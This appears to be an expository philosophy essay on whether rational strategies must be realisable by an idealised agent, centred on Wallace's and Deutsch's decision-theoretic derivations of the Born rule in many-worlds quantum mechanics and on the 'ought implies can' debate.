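# Must a rational strategy be one that an idealised agent could carry out?

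## What does it mean for a strategy to be realisable?

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose among the available acts, given what they want and believe. One question is whether a way of choosing can count as rational if nobody could choose that way. Suppose an adviser tells a trader always to buy shares that are going to rise. A trader who did this would beat every rival, but no trader knows in time which shares will rise, so the advice is useless. One could say that the adviser has described perfect trading, which real traders fall short of, or that the adviser has not described a way of trading at all.

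In *Three kinds of branching universe*, the philosopher of physics David Wallace (2005) rested two of his arguments on the assumption that a rational strategy "must actually be realisable in at least some ...". A footnote gives a variant, on which strategies must be "implementable in at least idealised circumstances". He had thought the assumption self-evident but found, mostly in conversation, that others did not generally accept it. He never published the paper, which has a note at the top that readers should not assume he still endorses it. Wallace (2018) returned to the idea in *A formal proof of the Born rule from decision-theoretic assumptions*, where he used the trader to ask what it could even mean for a strategy to be rational but physically impossible.

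A strategy here is a rule or preference order that fixes which act to choose in each decision an agent may face. The realisability requirement is the claim that a strategy is rational only if some idealised agent could carry it out. An idealised agent is like us but without some of our limits, such as those on memory, speed or precision. If the requirement were about real agents, hardly any strategy would meet it, since nobody calculates flawlessly. Wallace allows that a strategy that is literally impossible may still be an idealisation of a possible one, and he points out that perfect rationality is itself an idealisation. His wording does not settle which limits may be removed.

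### Acts, outcomes and expected utility

*Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella. The outcome of either act also depends on whether it rains, which she can't control. If she takes the umbrella, she stays dry but encumbered in any weather. If she leaves it, her hands are free, but she gets wet if it rains. Her preference order ranks being free and dry first, then encumbered and dry, then wet. Decision theorists normally require a preference order to be complete, so that she can compare any two options, and transitive, so that if she prefers A to B and B to C, she also prefers A to C.

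What she should do depends not only on how she ranks the outcomes but also on how likely rain is and how much worse it is to get wet than to carry an umbrella. Decision theorists express the strength of her preferences with numbers called utilities. Suppose wet is worth 0 to her, encumbered 5, and free and dry 10. The 5 means that carrying the umbrella is exactly as good, for her, as an even chance between getting wet and walking free. (Frank Ramsey proposed this way of measuring utility, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern later took it up; see the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, 2015.) With a 60 per cent chance of rain, leaving the umbrella is worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4 and taking it is worth 5, so she should take it. If the utilities were instead 2, 4 and 8, she would rank the outcomes the same way, but leaving the umbrella would be worth 4.4 and taking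 it 4, so she should leave it.

The quantity in these sums is the expected utility of an act:

$$EU(A)=\sum_o P_A(o)\,U(o)$$

To calculate the expected utility of an act, one multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability, supposing that the agent performs the act, and adds up the results. *Decision Theory, Philosophical Perspectives* gives the example of a bet in which an agent has an even chance of winning ten dollars or losing five, and assigns a utility of 100 to the win and −80 to the loss. The expected utility of the bet is 100 × ½ − 80 × ½ = 10. Declining has a utility of 0, so the agent should accept.

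The standard justification for multiplying and adding in this way, rather than, for instance, choosing the act whose worst outcome is least bad, is a representation theorem. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved one in 1944 for lotteries with known chances. Besides completeness and transitivity, they assumed continuity (if B lies between A and C in the agent's order, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B) and independence (an agent who likes B at least as much as A still does when the same chance of the same third prize is mixed into both). An agent's preferences meet these four conditions if and only if there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. That function is unique apart from the choice of a zero and a unit. In 1954, Leonard Savage proved a theorem that does not assume known chances. It derives both the agent's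 probabilities and the utilities from preferences among acts, under stronger conditions.

Such a theorem shows that an agent with orderly preferences chooses *as if* maximising expected utility, without having to calculate it. Another encyclopaedia article, *Decision Theory*, states explicitly that expected utility is a way of assessing the results of decision procedures, and that its defenders do not propose it as a procedure. The distinction is between a standard, which defines what makes a choice right, and a procedure, which is a method an agent can use to choose. A walker who takes her umbrella out of habit may meet the standard without calculating anything.

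The theorems give each agent some probabilities but do not tie those probabilities to anything in the world, which matters a good deal for quantum mechanics. Wallace notes that an agent who is 99 per cent sure that an apparently fair coin will land heads violates no principle of decision theory. Most decision theorists simply add a postulate that if you know the objective probability of something, you should believe it to that degree.

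### The act, the rule and the preference

Three things in the trader's case might have to be realisable: the act, the rule and the preference behind the rule. The act is buying a particular share on a particular morning. Any trader can do that, and occasionally a trader buys, by luck, the share that the adviser's rule selects. The rule is "buy what is going to rise". No trader can follow it, because following a rule takes more than happening to do what it requires. The preference is for owning shares that rise over shares that fall. Every trader has it, and nobody finds it absurd.

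Standard decision theory allows preferences among acts that no agent could perform. Savage's theorem needs an agent who ranks every possible assignment of outcomes to states of the world, including nonsensical ones, such as the assignment that gives the walker the same miserable wet stroll whether or not it rains. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this is nothing an agent could "even in principle choose to do or perform", and its *Notes to Decision Theory* reports that some critics consider such acts the main problem with Savage's result. Wallace also allows a fairly wide range of preferences. He treats them as dispositions, meaning what an agent would choose if confronted with a decision, however unlikely that decision is. For example, he has a definite preference between the presidency of the World Bank and a senior post in a terrorist group, although he never expects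 to choose between them.

It is therefore not quite clear what the requirement applies to. Wallace uses the word "strategy", and the trader's trouble is with a rule. But Wallace also applies the requirement to a desire, that of a man who wants to date someone with a prime number of atoms in their body. It is easy to move from rules to preferences, because a preference order over acts already fixes a choice in every decision. Still, someone could consistently hold that a rational rule must be one an agent could follow, but that a rational preference need not be one an agent could act on.

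### Branches, weights and the Born rule

Wallace wanted the requirement for an argument about quantum mechanics. Quantum mechanics describes a particle by a state, and a state can combine several possibilities at once, in what physicists call a superposition. If one measures an electron's spin along a vertical axis, the result is either up or down. Take an electron in the state

$$\sqrt{2/3}\,|\text{up}\rangle+\sqrt{1/3}\,|\text{down}\rangle .$$

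The numbers in front are the amplitudes of the two possibilities, and their squares are 2/3 and 1/3. (Amplitudes are in general complex numbers, and one squares their size.) Under the Born rule, named after the physicist Max Born, the probability of an outcome equals its squared amplitude. If we measure a great many electrons in this state, we should find about two thirds of them up. Most of the theory's experimental tests rely on this rule. Adlam and Barandes (2026), in *Against Many Worlds*, point out that physicists have confirmed its predictions in some cases to 13 decimal places.

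In the textbook account a measurement makes the state collapse: one possibility survives, with the probability that the Born rule gives it, and the other vanishes. Hugh Everett proposed in the 1950s that there is no collapse. On his view the Schrödinger equation, which is deterministic, governs everything, detectors and experimenters included. The philosopher Simon Saunders (2021), in *The Everett Interpretation*, sets out what follows. Suppose a detector is built so that an up electron always takes it from "ready" to "reads up", and a down electron always takes it to "reads down". The equation preserves superpositions, so the electron above must produce

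$$\sqrt{2/3}\,|\text{up}\rangle|\text{reads up}\rangle+\sqrt{1/3}\,|\text{down}\rangle|\text{reads down}\rangle .$$

An experimenter who looks at the detector also becomes part of the superposition. She sees "up" in one term and "down" in the other, and nothing in the theory removes either term.

Decoherence explains why she notices nothing odd. The two terms could in principle interfere with each other, as waves do. But a detector is a large object, and its constant contact with air and light very quickly makes the interference negligible. From then on each term evolves almost exactly as if the other did not exist, and looks from the inside like an ordinary classical world. Each of these approximately classical histories is a branch, and its squared amplitude is its weight. The up branch has weight 2/3 and the down branch 1/3. If some later event splits the up branch again, the weights of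 the pieces still add up to 2/3. Such events also happen outside the laboratory. Saunders lists thermal fluctuations and the scattering of light among the processes that cause branching all the time.

Everettian quantum mechanics takes this picture literally, which makes probability a puzzle. We ordinarily assign a probability of 2/3 to something that may or may not happen, but here both results happen. An experimenter who knows the quantum state and can solve the equation knows everything that will follow, so she has nothing to be uncertain about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Many-Worlds Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics* (2002) argues that it is senseless for her to ask how probable it is that she will get "up" instead of "down", since she will have a successor who sees "up" and another who sees "down". Adlam and Barandes, who think the puzzle has no solution, compare a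 jar of 100 marbles, 43 of them red. The fraction of red marbles is 43 per cent, but it is not the probability of anything until somebody draws a marble, and nothing in the many-worlds picture corresponds to the draw. The weights are never negative and add up to one, but that is not enough to make them probabilities, since the same is true of the shares of a body's mass that lie in its various parts.

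Even if one sets that aside, one must still explain why the weights, rather than some other numbers, should serve as probabilities. The obvious rival is branch counting, which gives every branch equal probability. If the spin measurement produces two branches, up and down get ½ each. Physicists made arguments of this sort in the 1970s, and critics discredited them, according to *Many Retrocausal Worlds* (2025). Branch counting certainly gives bad results. Saunders shows that after a long series of measurements, the vast majority of branches contain about as many ups as downs, whatever the amplitudes were. The problem begins to appear after only three spin measurements, each on a fresh electron in the same state as ours. Four of the eight branches contain at least two ups, so the chance of two or more ups is one half by counting. By weight it is 20/27, or about 74 per cent, and the frequencies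 observed in real laboratories follow the weights.

The choice of rule can change whether an agent should accept a bet. Suppose a win is worth 100 and a loss −80, as before, and the agent wins in the down branch and loses in the up branch. The bet's expected utility is 100 × 1/3 − 80 × 2/3 = −20 under the Born rule and 10 under branch counting. An agent who follows the Born rule therefore rejects the bet, while one who counts branches accepts it.

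Wallace, following the physicist David Deutsch, uses decision theory to define probability in terms of betting preferences. Two sets of an agent's successors are equally probable if the agent is indifferent as to which set receives a given reward. The puzzle then becomes which strategy is rational for an agent who is about to branch. Wallace has a theorem that, given certain axioms, the only rational strategy is to follow the Born rule.

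### How a strategy can fail to be realisable

Sometimes no available act carries the strategy out. Suppose an agent's strategy is to merge the up and down branches again whenever the bet has gone badly in one of them. The instruction is clear, and the agent might know everything relevant to it. But as Wallace says when setting out which acts an agent has, nobody confined to a single branch can make branches merge. The prime-number date is meant as a similar case, since nothing the man can do moves him even slightly towards his goal. It is less clear-cut, though, because ignorance stops him at least as much as a lack of available acts. His date might have a prime number of atoms by luck, and if he could count atoms he could choose accordingly.

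The trader's problem is ignorance. The acts are available, and there is a fact about which shares will rise, but the trader cannot learn or compute which act the strategy requires. Wallace describes a more extreme case, an agent who wants as many successors as possible. She would have to keep track of every quantum decay and every other microscopic event that splits the world, although none of them has any effect she can detect. She would also have to calculate how much branching each of her acts will cause over the lifetime of the universe.

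She may be worse off than that, because the quantity she cares about, the number of her successors, may not be defined. How finely to divide the quantum state into branches is a choice, known as coarse-graining, and a finer division turns one branch into many. Wallace holds that the number of successors varies wildly with the division, and that there is no finest division to give a true figure. The weight of the up result stays at 2/3 whichever division is used. More information would solve the trader's problem, and a vastly better memory might help someone who had to track decays, but neither helps an agent whose goal refers to a number that does not exist. Saunders also calls the number of branches undefined, though *Branch-counting in the Everett Interpretation of quantum mechanics* (2022) defends a different way of counting, whose ratios agree with the Born rule.

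## Where does the many-worlds argument use the requirement?

In 1999, Deutsch gave the first version of the argument that an Everettian agent must follow the Born rule. It did not rely on any claim about what agents can carry out. Wallace added the realisability requirement some years later, when he had to explain why an agent should not care how many branches her acts produce.

### Deutsch's game

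Deutsch (1999), in *Quantum Theory of Probability and Decisions*, removed from decision theory every assumption that mentions probability. He asked how a rational player would value a game in which somebody measures a quantum system and pays her according to the result. The value of a game is the sure payoff she would find exactly as good as playing. Deutsch assumed that adding a fixed sum to every payoff adds that sum to the value, and that the value of the banker's side of a game is the negative of the value of the player's side. He also assumed that the player does not mind if a game of equal value replaces one of her payoffs.

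These rules already fix the value of a game with two results of equal amplitude, which Deutsch called the pivotal result of his paper. Suppose the player gets $x_1$ on one result and $x_2$ on the other, and call the value of the game $V$. The banker gets $-x_1$ or $-x_2$, so the banker's side is worth $-V$. Now pay the banker an extra $x_1+x_2$ in either case. The banker ends up with $x_2$ where the player would have had $x_1$, and with $x_1$ where she would have had $x_2$. Because the amplitudes are equal, this is the same game as the player's, and so

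$$V=-V+x_1+x_2,\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad V=\tfrac12(x_1+x_2).$$

A bet that pays 100 or −80 with equal amplitudes is therefore worth 10, although nobody has assumed that the results are equally probable.

Deutsch extends this to any number of equal amplitudes, and deals with unequal ones by splitting them until they are equal. In the electron bet, up has weight 2/3 and pays −80, while down has weight 1/3 and pays 100. Deutsch adds a second quantum system, which goes into an equal superposition of two states if the electron is up and into a third state if it is down. This gives three terms of equal amplitude. He attaches small extra payoffs to them, say +1 and −1 to the two up terms and nothing to the down term. By the pivotal result, this extra game is worth 0, so the player is indifferent to playing it. The combined game has three equal amplitudes and pays −79, −81 or 100. Its value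 is −60/3 = −20, as the Born rule requires.

Barnum, Caves and colleagues (1999), in *Quantum Probability from Decision Theory?*, replied that the derivation fails because it includes hidden assumptions about probability. Wallace (2002), in *Everettian Rationality*, defended Deutsch. He argued that Deutsch's critics had treated measurement as a basic notion, whereas for an Everettian it is a physical process like any other, and one process can fit two descriptions. If two games are the same process under different descriptions, a rational player must value them equally. But Wallace also found an unstated premise in Deutsch's argument and named it measurement neutrality. It is the assumption that an agent knows everything about a measurement that matters to her decision if she knows the system, its state and the quantity to be measured.

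Wallace gave an example to show that measurement neutrality is not trivial. Two devices measure the same spin, and the agent wins money if the result is up. The first device produces one up branch and one down branch. In the second, an up result triggers a quantum random-number generator, so the device produces a trillion up branches and one down branch. An agent who counts branches thinks she has an even chance of winning with the first device and is almost certain to win with the second. Measurement neutrality rules out her preference for the second device, but only by assumption, and she could fairly ask what is wrong with that preference.

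Wallace's answer in that paper depended on Saunders's view that someone about to branch should be uncertain which of her successors she will become. On this view, the random-number generator only adds a further uncertainty, about something she does not care about. Many philosophers reject the view because the agent may know everything that is going to happen, so Wallace wanted an answer for them as well.

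### How the requirement came in

Wallace (2003), in *Quantum Probability from Subjective Likelihood*, replaced measurement neutrality with a principle he called equivalence: events of equal weight are equally likely. To find out what equivalence takes for granted, he listed the ways in which one bet on heads or tails can differ from another:

1. The stakes may differ.
2. Some of the agent's successors may get further rewards or punishments that depend on microscopic details.
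3. The results may differ in a way nobody cares about, such as the colour of the letters that spell "heads".
4. The total weight of the heads branches may differ.
5. The weights may be the same while the number of successors who see heads differs.

Her choice may depend on differences in stakes, side payments and weights without conflicting with equivalence, but it plainly should not depend on the colour of the letters. Wallace reports that the main objection he met in conversation concerned the number of successors. If a hundred of my descendants will see heads and only one will see tails, the objection goes, surely I should bet on heads, whatever the weights.

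Wallace replied that the number of descendants has no even roughly stable definition. He concluded that, as a matter of physics, there is no such number. He also concluded that, whatever definition one picks, no physically realised agent has any hope of learning the number, and that a rational way of deciding should not depend on a wild guess. This second conclusion already relies on something like the realisability requirement, but he did not state it as an assumption.

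Wallace did state the requirement when he revised the paper in 2005. In the revised version, *Quantum Probability from Subjective Likelihood*, published in a journal in 2007, he argues for branching indifference, the axiom that an agent does not care about extra branching that leaves every reward unchanged. His "epistemic" objection is that an agent who did care about branching would have to track countless microscopic events that have no detectable effect on her, which no agent could plausibly do. His "small-world" objection is that she could never finish adding up the consequences of an act. Wallace then says that both objections rest on the realisability requirement.

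The same passage appears almost word for word in the unpublished *Three kinds of branching universe*. Wallace put a warning at the top of that manuscript, but it gives no reason to think he withdrew the requirement. He also put the requirement forward in the revised article and used it again in the later proof.

The epistemic objection depends on branching happening all the time. If the universe split only once, in a laboratory, an agent could easily count the resulting branches and care about them. But branching also happens outside the laboratory. Wallace thinks its main source is probably chaotic processes, which magnify microscopic differences in ordinary matter. He estimates at least trillions of splits per second, but adds that any count is arbitrary.

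The agent might not need an exact count, because she could choose whatever she expects to give her the most successors, just as a trader buys the shares he expects to rise. Even with the trillion-branch device, where the right choice looks obvious because the background splitting happens to winners and losers alike, her estimate is safe only if both groups split at almost exactly the same rate. Suppose that each branch divides in two a trillion times a second, and that the losers' branches do so more often by one part in a trillion. The losers then double in number relative to the winners every second, and in about forty seconds they wipe out a lead of a trillion to one. To know which device gives her more winners than losers a minute from now, she would have to know the rates of splitting to better than one part in a trillion. The weights are much easier to work with because, as Wallace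 points out, the weight of an ordinary, large-scale result usually stays about the same when microscopic details change.

This makes it hard to believe that anyone could act on a preference for more successors, even approximately. But it is still an objection about what agents can know and do. Someone who thinks the right choice may be one that no agent can identify will accept the objection but deny that the preference is irrational.

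### The theorem and its axioms

The full proof is in *A formal proof of the Born rule from decision-theoretic assumptions*. The paper carries a 2018 date, but Wallace wrote it about nine years after Deutsch's article, as a preliminary version of a chapter for a book that came out in 2010. The agent in the theorem is choosing between bets on quantum measurements. She believes, correctly, that the Everett interpretation is true, and she knows the weights of the possible results. Each act takes her branch into a new quantum state, in which some of her successors receive one reward and some another. If her preferences among acts satisfy the axioms, there is a utility function $u$, unique apart from the choice of a zero and a unit, such that she prefers one act to another exactly when it has the higher value of

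$$EU(A)=\sum_r w_A(r)\,u(r).$$

Here $w_A(r)$ is the total weight of the branches in which act $A$ leads to reward $r$. This is the usual expected utility formula, except that the weights determine the probabilities, which Savage's theorem leaves open.

Some of Wallace's axioms, which he calls axioms of richness, concern which acts are available. The agent can always give any reward to all of her successors. She can split her branch into any number of branches, with any weights that add up to the original weight. If two situations carry the same reward, she can erase the differences between them through acts that bring both to exactly the same quantum state, as when someone pockets her winnings and throws away all record of the result. Finally, if an act is available, so are all acts that differ from it by a small enough amount.

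The axioms of rationality constrain what the agent may prefer. In the table, a macrostate is a set of quantum states that are alike in every respect the agent could care about or control.

| Axiom | What it requires of the agent | How Wallace defends it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering | She ranks the available acts consistently | Without a ranking she could not, in general, form and act on coherent preferences |
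| Diachronic consistency | If all her future selves would prefer one way of continuing, she prefers it now | An agent in constant conflict with her future selves could not act deliberately |
| Microstate indifference | She does not care which state she is in within a macrostate | It follows from what a macrostate is |
| Branching indifference | She does not care about branching that leaves every reward unchanged | No physically realisable agent could act on such a concern |
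| Continuity | Changing two acts very slightly does not change which she prefers | No physically realisable agent can tell acts apart with unlimited precision |
| State supervenience | Her preferences depend only on the physical states that the acts produce | Acts that produce the same state do not differ in any relevant physical respect |

Wallace's defence of the first two axioms is also about what agents can do, but in a broader sense. He admits that an agent can violate ordering in artificial cases. If she knew that she would always be offered three acts out of a fixed ten, she could pick a favourite for each possible trio at random, with no ranking behind her choices. Real decisions have no definite list of options, and trying to pin one down would take too much effort. For diachronic consistency, he gives the example of someone who asks a friend not to let him order another glass of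 wine after his second. We can make sense of this conflict between his present and future selves because it is an exception. In an Everettian universe, an agent branches all the time, and if she were in conflict with her successors at every branching, she could not carry out any plan.

Diachronic consistency excludes a rule that the philosopher David Albert proposed as a joke. The agent multiplies the weight of each branch by her body mass in that branch, because there is "more of her" where she is fatter. She has no interest in dieting for its own sake, but before a bet she wants her winning selves to gain weight and her losing selves to slim down. Those later selves will not want to do either, so she has a motive to hire minders to force them.

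The argument relies directly on the realisability requirement to justify branching indifference and continuity. Wallace says that both, along with the richness axiom about small changes, reflect the limits of any physically realisable agent. An agent could not act on a preference about branching in practice, because branching is "uncontrollable and ever-present in an Everettian universe". He also defends these axioms on the ground that they stop a strategy from depending on features of the mathematical model, such as a definite number of branches, that have no counterpart in the physics.

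The requirement also has some bearing on state supervenience. Wallace represents a series of measurements by its final result alone, as though the agent had performed a single act. He imagines a sceptic asking why the intermediate steps should not matter. His preferred answer is that ignoring them is the counterpart over time of branching indifference and can be defended in the same way. A reader who rejects his case for branching indifference may therefore doubt this part of the set-up too.

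Later in the same paper, Wallace answers the suggestion that any transitive preference order is rationally acceptable. He says that each of his rationality axioms is needed for agency, makes the agent treat a state of affairs the same way however it is described, or ensures that a strategy is "physically performable in at least an idealised sense". He says only that strategies which fail this last test are not "interesting", which is a weaker charge than irrationality. Elsewhere, when the sceptic asks why a rational strategy must be physically possible at all, Wallace replies in part that at least one possible strategy is rational, namely the Born rule. This will satisfy someone who fears that rational action might be impossible in a branching universe, but not someone who thinks rationality demands counting branches, because that person denies that following the Born rule is rational.

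Wallace's book *The Emergent Multiverse* (2012) is now a standard source for the approach, and branching indifference remains among its most controversial premises. The mathematics has been less controversial. In *Analysis of Wallace's Proof of the Born Rule in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (2015), Mandolesi rebuilt the proof in simpler notation, identified some problems and suggested corrections. In a second paper of that title (2018), Mandolesi examined the axioms and concluded that the justification of most of them is problematic and at times contradictory, and that they are not reasonable enough to count as demands of rationality. If so, the theorem is mathematically sound but does not establish how an Everettian should bet.

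### Games C and D

The proof begins with bets on results of equal weight. In bet A the agent wins a reward if an electron is up, and in bet B she wins the same reward if it is down. After either bet, her successors erase the record of the spin, leaving only the reward or its absence. If up and down have equal amplitudes, the two bets leave the same quantum state, with half the weight on a reward and half on no reward. By state supervenience, she must be indifferent between them. If the amplitudes were unequal, the two final states would differ and the argument would fail.

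Wallace then compares two games whose weights are not so obviously alike. In game C somebody measures our electron, with weight 2/3 for up and 1/3 for down, and the agent gets a reward if it is up. In game D somebody measures a system with three possible results, each of weight 1/3, and she gets the reward on the first two. The final states are

$$C:\ \sqrt{2/3}\,|\text{up}\rangle|\text{reward}\rangle+\sqrt{1/3}\,|\text{down}\rangle|\text{nothing}\rangle$$

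$$D:\ \sqrt{1/3}\,|1\rangle|\text{reward}\rangle+\sqrt{1/3}\,|2\rangle|\text{reward}\rangle+\sqrt{1/3}\,|3\rangle|\text{nothing}\rangle .$$

An agent who counts branches prefers D, because she wins in two of three branches instead of one of two. The proof that she should be indifferent is as follows.

1. After game C, the successor who has won can perform an act that splits her branch into two of equal weight, X and Y, with the reward in both. Each has weight 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3.
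2. She keeps her reward whatever happens, so by branching indifference she does not care whether she performs this act.
3. None of the agent's successors cares, so by diachronic consistency the agent does not care now. She is indifferent between game C and game C with the extra split.
4. Game C with the extra split ends in three branches of weight 1/3, two of them with a reward, as game D does. Only the records differ, and the successors can erase them. Erasing may itself cause branching, so Wallace appeals to branching indifference a second time to show that they do not mind.
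5. After the erasures the two games leave the same quantum state. By state supervenience the agent is indifferent between them, and by ordering she is indifferent between C and D as they stood at the start.

Without branching indifference, the argument fails at the second step. A successor who liked branching for its own sake would want to perform the split, and one who disliked it would refuse. In either case, the agent could not treat the two versions of game C as equally good.

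The same method shows that an agent must be indifferent between any two acts that give the same weight to each of finitely many rewards. A short further argument shows that, of two acts with the same two rewards, she must prefer the one that gives more weight to the better reward. Wallace can then measure utility in the usual way, with weights in place of chances. Suppose the best reward has utility 1, the worst 0 and some middling reward 1/2. Take an act that gives the best reward weight 0.3, the middling one 0.4 and the worst 0.3. The successors who hold the middling reward would not mind exchanging it for an even split between the best and the worst. After the exchange the best reward has weight 0.3 + 0.4 × ½ = 0.5, which is also the expected utility of the original act. By diachronic consistency, the agent is indifferent between that act and a simple bet that gives the best reward weight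 0.5. Any act with finitely many rewards reduces to a simple bet in this way, and she ranks simple bets by the weight they give the best reward.

The argument so far has not used the continuity axiom. Wallace uses it only to rule out rewards that are infinitely or infinitesimally better than others, and to extend the theorem to acts with infinitely many rewards. He grants that one might be able to relax it. The proof therefore needs only one of the two axioms he derives from the limits of realisable agents, branching indifference.

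### The case against counting branches

Wallace also uses a pair of acts to show what is wrong with branch counting. The first act is a spin measurement followed by a reward of utility $r$ in the up branch. The second is the same, except that the successor who wins then makes another measurement with two possible results, on which nothing depends. By branching indifference, this successor does not care about the further measurement, and by diachronic consistency, the original agent should not care either. But an agent who counts branches values the first act at $r/2$, because one of her two successors wins, and the second at $2r/3$, because two of three do. For her, the further measurement raises the value of the bet.

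Wallace says that branch counting violates the combination of the two axioms. Which axiom an agent violates depends on how she counts branches, and this affects how much Wallace needs the realisability requirement.

Suppose she averages the reward over the final branches, counting each equally, which gives $r/2$ and $2r/3$. Her winning successor will have a reward of $r$ in every branch, so the successor's average is $r$ with or without the second measurement. The successor is therefore indifferent, as branching indifference requires, but the original agent wants the measurement made. She is in the same position as the agent with Albert's rule, who wanted her successors to diet, and diachronic consistency is enough to exclude her.

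She might instead divide the probability equally at each split. Up then gets ½ and keeps it however often the up branch divides later, so both acts are worth $r/2$ and she has no conflict with her successors. But she can value acts differently when they lead to the same outcome by different routes. In his unpublished paper, Wallace compares two tosses, the second of which takes place only if the first lands heads, with a single event that produces the same three branches at once. Her rule gives heads a probability of ½ in the first case and 2/3 in the second, even though the two futures are identical once her successors have erased the irrelevant details. Wallace concluded that no strategy would satisfy his principles in a universe with branches but no weights, where splits like these are common. In quantum mechanics, valuing acts this way violates state supervenience.

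An agent who wants as many happy successors as possible does better. She adds up the rewards in all her branches instead of averaging them, so the first act is worth $r$ to her and the second $2r$. Her winning successor also prefers two branches with a reward to one and makes the second measurement, so there is no conflict over time. The agent's preferences depend only on the final state. She violates branching indifference. She also violates continuity, since the slightest change to an act can add another branch. But if we grant her a definite number of branches to count, as the model does, she can satisfy every other rationality axiom in the table. To call her irrational, Wallace needs either the premise that a rational strategy must be one an agent could carry out, or the claim that the number she wants to increase does not exist.

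## Must a standard of rationality be one that an agent could follow?

Wallace gave two short arguments for the realisability requirement in *Three kinds of branching universe*, one about what it takes to have a desire and the other about what decision theory is for. In the second, Wallace says decision theory is partly normative, since we use it to work out what we should do and to criticise people who do otherwise. It is also partly descriptive, since it is an idealised account of how people decide. He thinks it could serve neither purpose if it required something "wildly beyond even our idealised abilities".

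The rule "always buy shares that are going to rise", from Wallace's later paper, fails on both counts. It gives a trader no guidance. Nobody would call a trader irrational just for buying a share that later fell, or predict that a perfectly rational trader never makes a loss.

### The guidance argument

Wallace states his argument in a couple of sentences. More fully, it might go like this:

1. A theory of rational choice should guide agents, provide a basis for criticising them, and describe in idealised form how they decide.
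2. A theory cannot guide agents if it requires what even an idealised agent could not do.
3. Nobody deserves criticism for failing to do what even an idealised agent could not do.
4. If a theory has agents doing what even an idealised agent could not do, it does not describe how they decide, even in idealised form.
5. So a correct theory of rational choice never requires a strategy that no idealised agent could carry out.
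6. A strategy is rational only if a correct theory of rational choice could require someone to follow it.
7. So a strategy is rational only if some idealised agent could carry it out.

Wallace does not argue for steps 2 to 4, but Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, defends something close to them for reasons unrelated to quantum mechanics. He considers the sense of "ought" that depends on what the agent believes. If you give a friend with a headache some pills that you justifiably believe are painkillers, you have done what you ought to do in this sense, even if the pills are really rat poison. Hedden gives this "ought" the same three roles: it guides us, it is the basis for praise and criticism, and it lets us predict what a rational person will do. He argues that each role separately supports the principle that "ought implies can", so the argument still works if no single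 sense of "ought" plays all three.

### Which sense of "can"?

"Ought implies can" is a family of principles, because "ought" and "can" each have several senses. Stern, in *Does 'Ought' Imply 'Can'?*, warns that the principle, though plausible in some form, is easy to misconstrue. Vranas (2007), in *I Ought, Therefore I Can*, defends a version on which people are obligated to do only what they have the ability and the opportunity to do. He argues that obligations correspond to reasons for action, that reasons for action correspond to potential actions, and that potential actions correspond to ability plus opportunity.

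The trader passes this test because he lacks only the knowledge of which shares will rise. So Vranas's principle excludes an instruction to merge two branches, which nobody has the ability to do, but not the instruction to "buy what is going to rise".

Guidance, in step 2, takes more than ability and opportunity, because an instruction does not help someone who cannot tell what it requires. Hedden requires that agents typically be in a position to know what they ought to do. They may still fail to know it because they make a mistake or never consider the question, and they need not consciously use the theory. The trader is in no position to know which shares to buy, so the adviser's rule fails this condition.

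Hughes (2018), in *Luminosity Failure, Normative Guidance and the Principle 'Ought-Implies-Can'*, denies that obligations must give even this much guidance. In one of his examples of moral obligation, Asha must give a patient morphine if he is in extreme pain. Suppose the pain fades so gradually that she cannot tell one moment's pain from the next. Then if she knows that it is extreme now, it must still be extreme a moment later. If she could know that the pain was extreme whenever it was, she would know it at that later moment too, and so on, and the pain would never stop being extreme. Since it does stop, at some moment she has the obligation but is in no position to know it. Hughes concludes that a genuine obligation may fail to guide. If so, the fact that an impossible obligation would give no guidance is not enough to show that it is no obligation. In *Guidance, Obligations and Ability*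 (2018), Hughes concludes that this argument for "ought implies can" fails even on its most plausible interpretation.

This is less of a problem for Wallace than for a principle about all moral obligations. Asha cannot know what she should do only when she is near a borderline, and Hedden asks only that agents should typically be able to know. But someone who wants as many successors as possible cannot know what to do in almost any choice.

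Ability alone is again not enough for step 3. We excuse the trader who bought a share that fell, since he could not have known it would, even though he was able to buy another. Hedden also finds it plausible that agents are not open to criticism for acts they were in no position to know were wrong. Step 4 requires that an agent's beliefs and desires could produce the choice, at least roughly. An economist can usefully describe traders as flawless calculators if real traders come close enough. But no beliefs or desires that a trader could have would reliably lead him to the shares that will rise tomorrow, and Wallace says that no strategy can even approximate caring about the number of branches.

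These principles do not yet establish Wallace's conclusion. We guide and criticise real people, whereas the realisability requirement is about what some idealised agent could do. If guidance and fair criticism depend on what real people can do, the argument rules out much more than Wallace wants, including the perfect consistency that decision theory requires of everyone. If they depend on what an idealised agent could do, it is unclear why we should criticise people for failing to do what only superhuman versions of them could do.

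Formal theories of rationality often assume that rational agents are logically omniscient. Ralph Wedgwood's *The Value of Rationality* (2017) discusses the worry that if we cannot meet such requirements, they cannot determine how we ought to think (Kiesewetter 2019, *Review of The Value of Rationality by Ralph Wedgwood*). According to Hasan's review of the book, Wedgwood answers that what a person "can" think depends on the context. When the topic is ideal rationality, it is enough that the rational way of thinking is metaphysically possible. In more realistic contexts, fewer ways of thinking are available, so the requirements are weaker.

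Wedgwood's answer keeps the link between "ought" and "can", but it isn't enough to support Wallace's objection. Metaphysical possibility is usually thought to be much broader than physical possibility. A being that is aware of every radioactive decay in the universe as it happens would presumably break the laws of physics, but there is no obvious contradiction in the idea. If the number of branches were well defined, such a being could try to maximise it, so the strategy would be available in the context of ideal rationality. Wallace's objection is that no *physically realisable* agent could do this. He needs a sense of "can" that is stricter than metaphysical possibility but not limited to what real people can do, and the guidance argument does not show why that sense is the right one.

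### Standards and procedures

One can also reject the guidance argument by denying that a theory of rational choice has to guide anybody. On this view, a standard can be correct even if nobody can use it as a procedure, just as a patient's actual condition makes a diagnosis correct even if no test can detect it.

The distinction is familiar from debates about act-utilitarianism, the view that an act is right if and only if it leads to the best outcome. Some critics rejected the theory because it is difficult to apply in practice. Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, replied that these critics had confused an account of what makes acts right with a procedure for making decisions. If act-utilitarianism is only an account of what makes acts right, it can be true even though we cannot work out which act is best.

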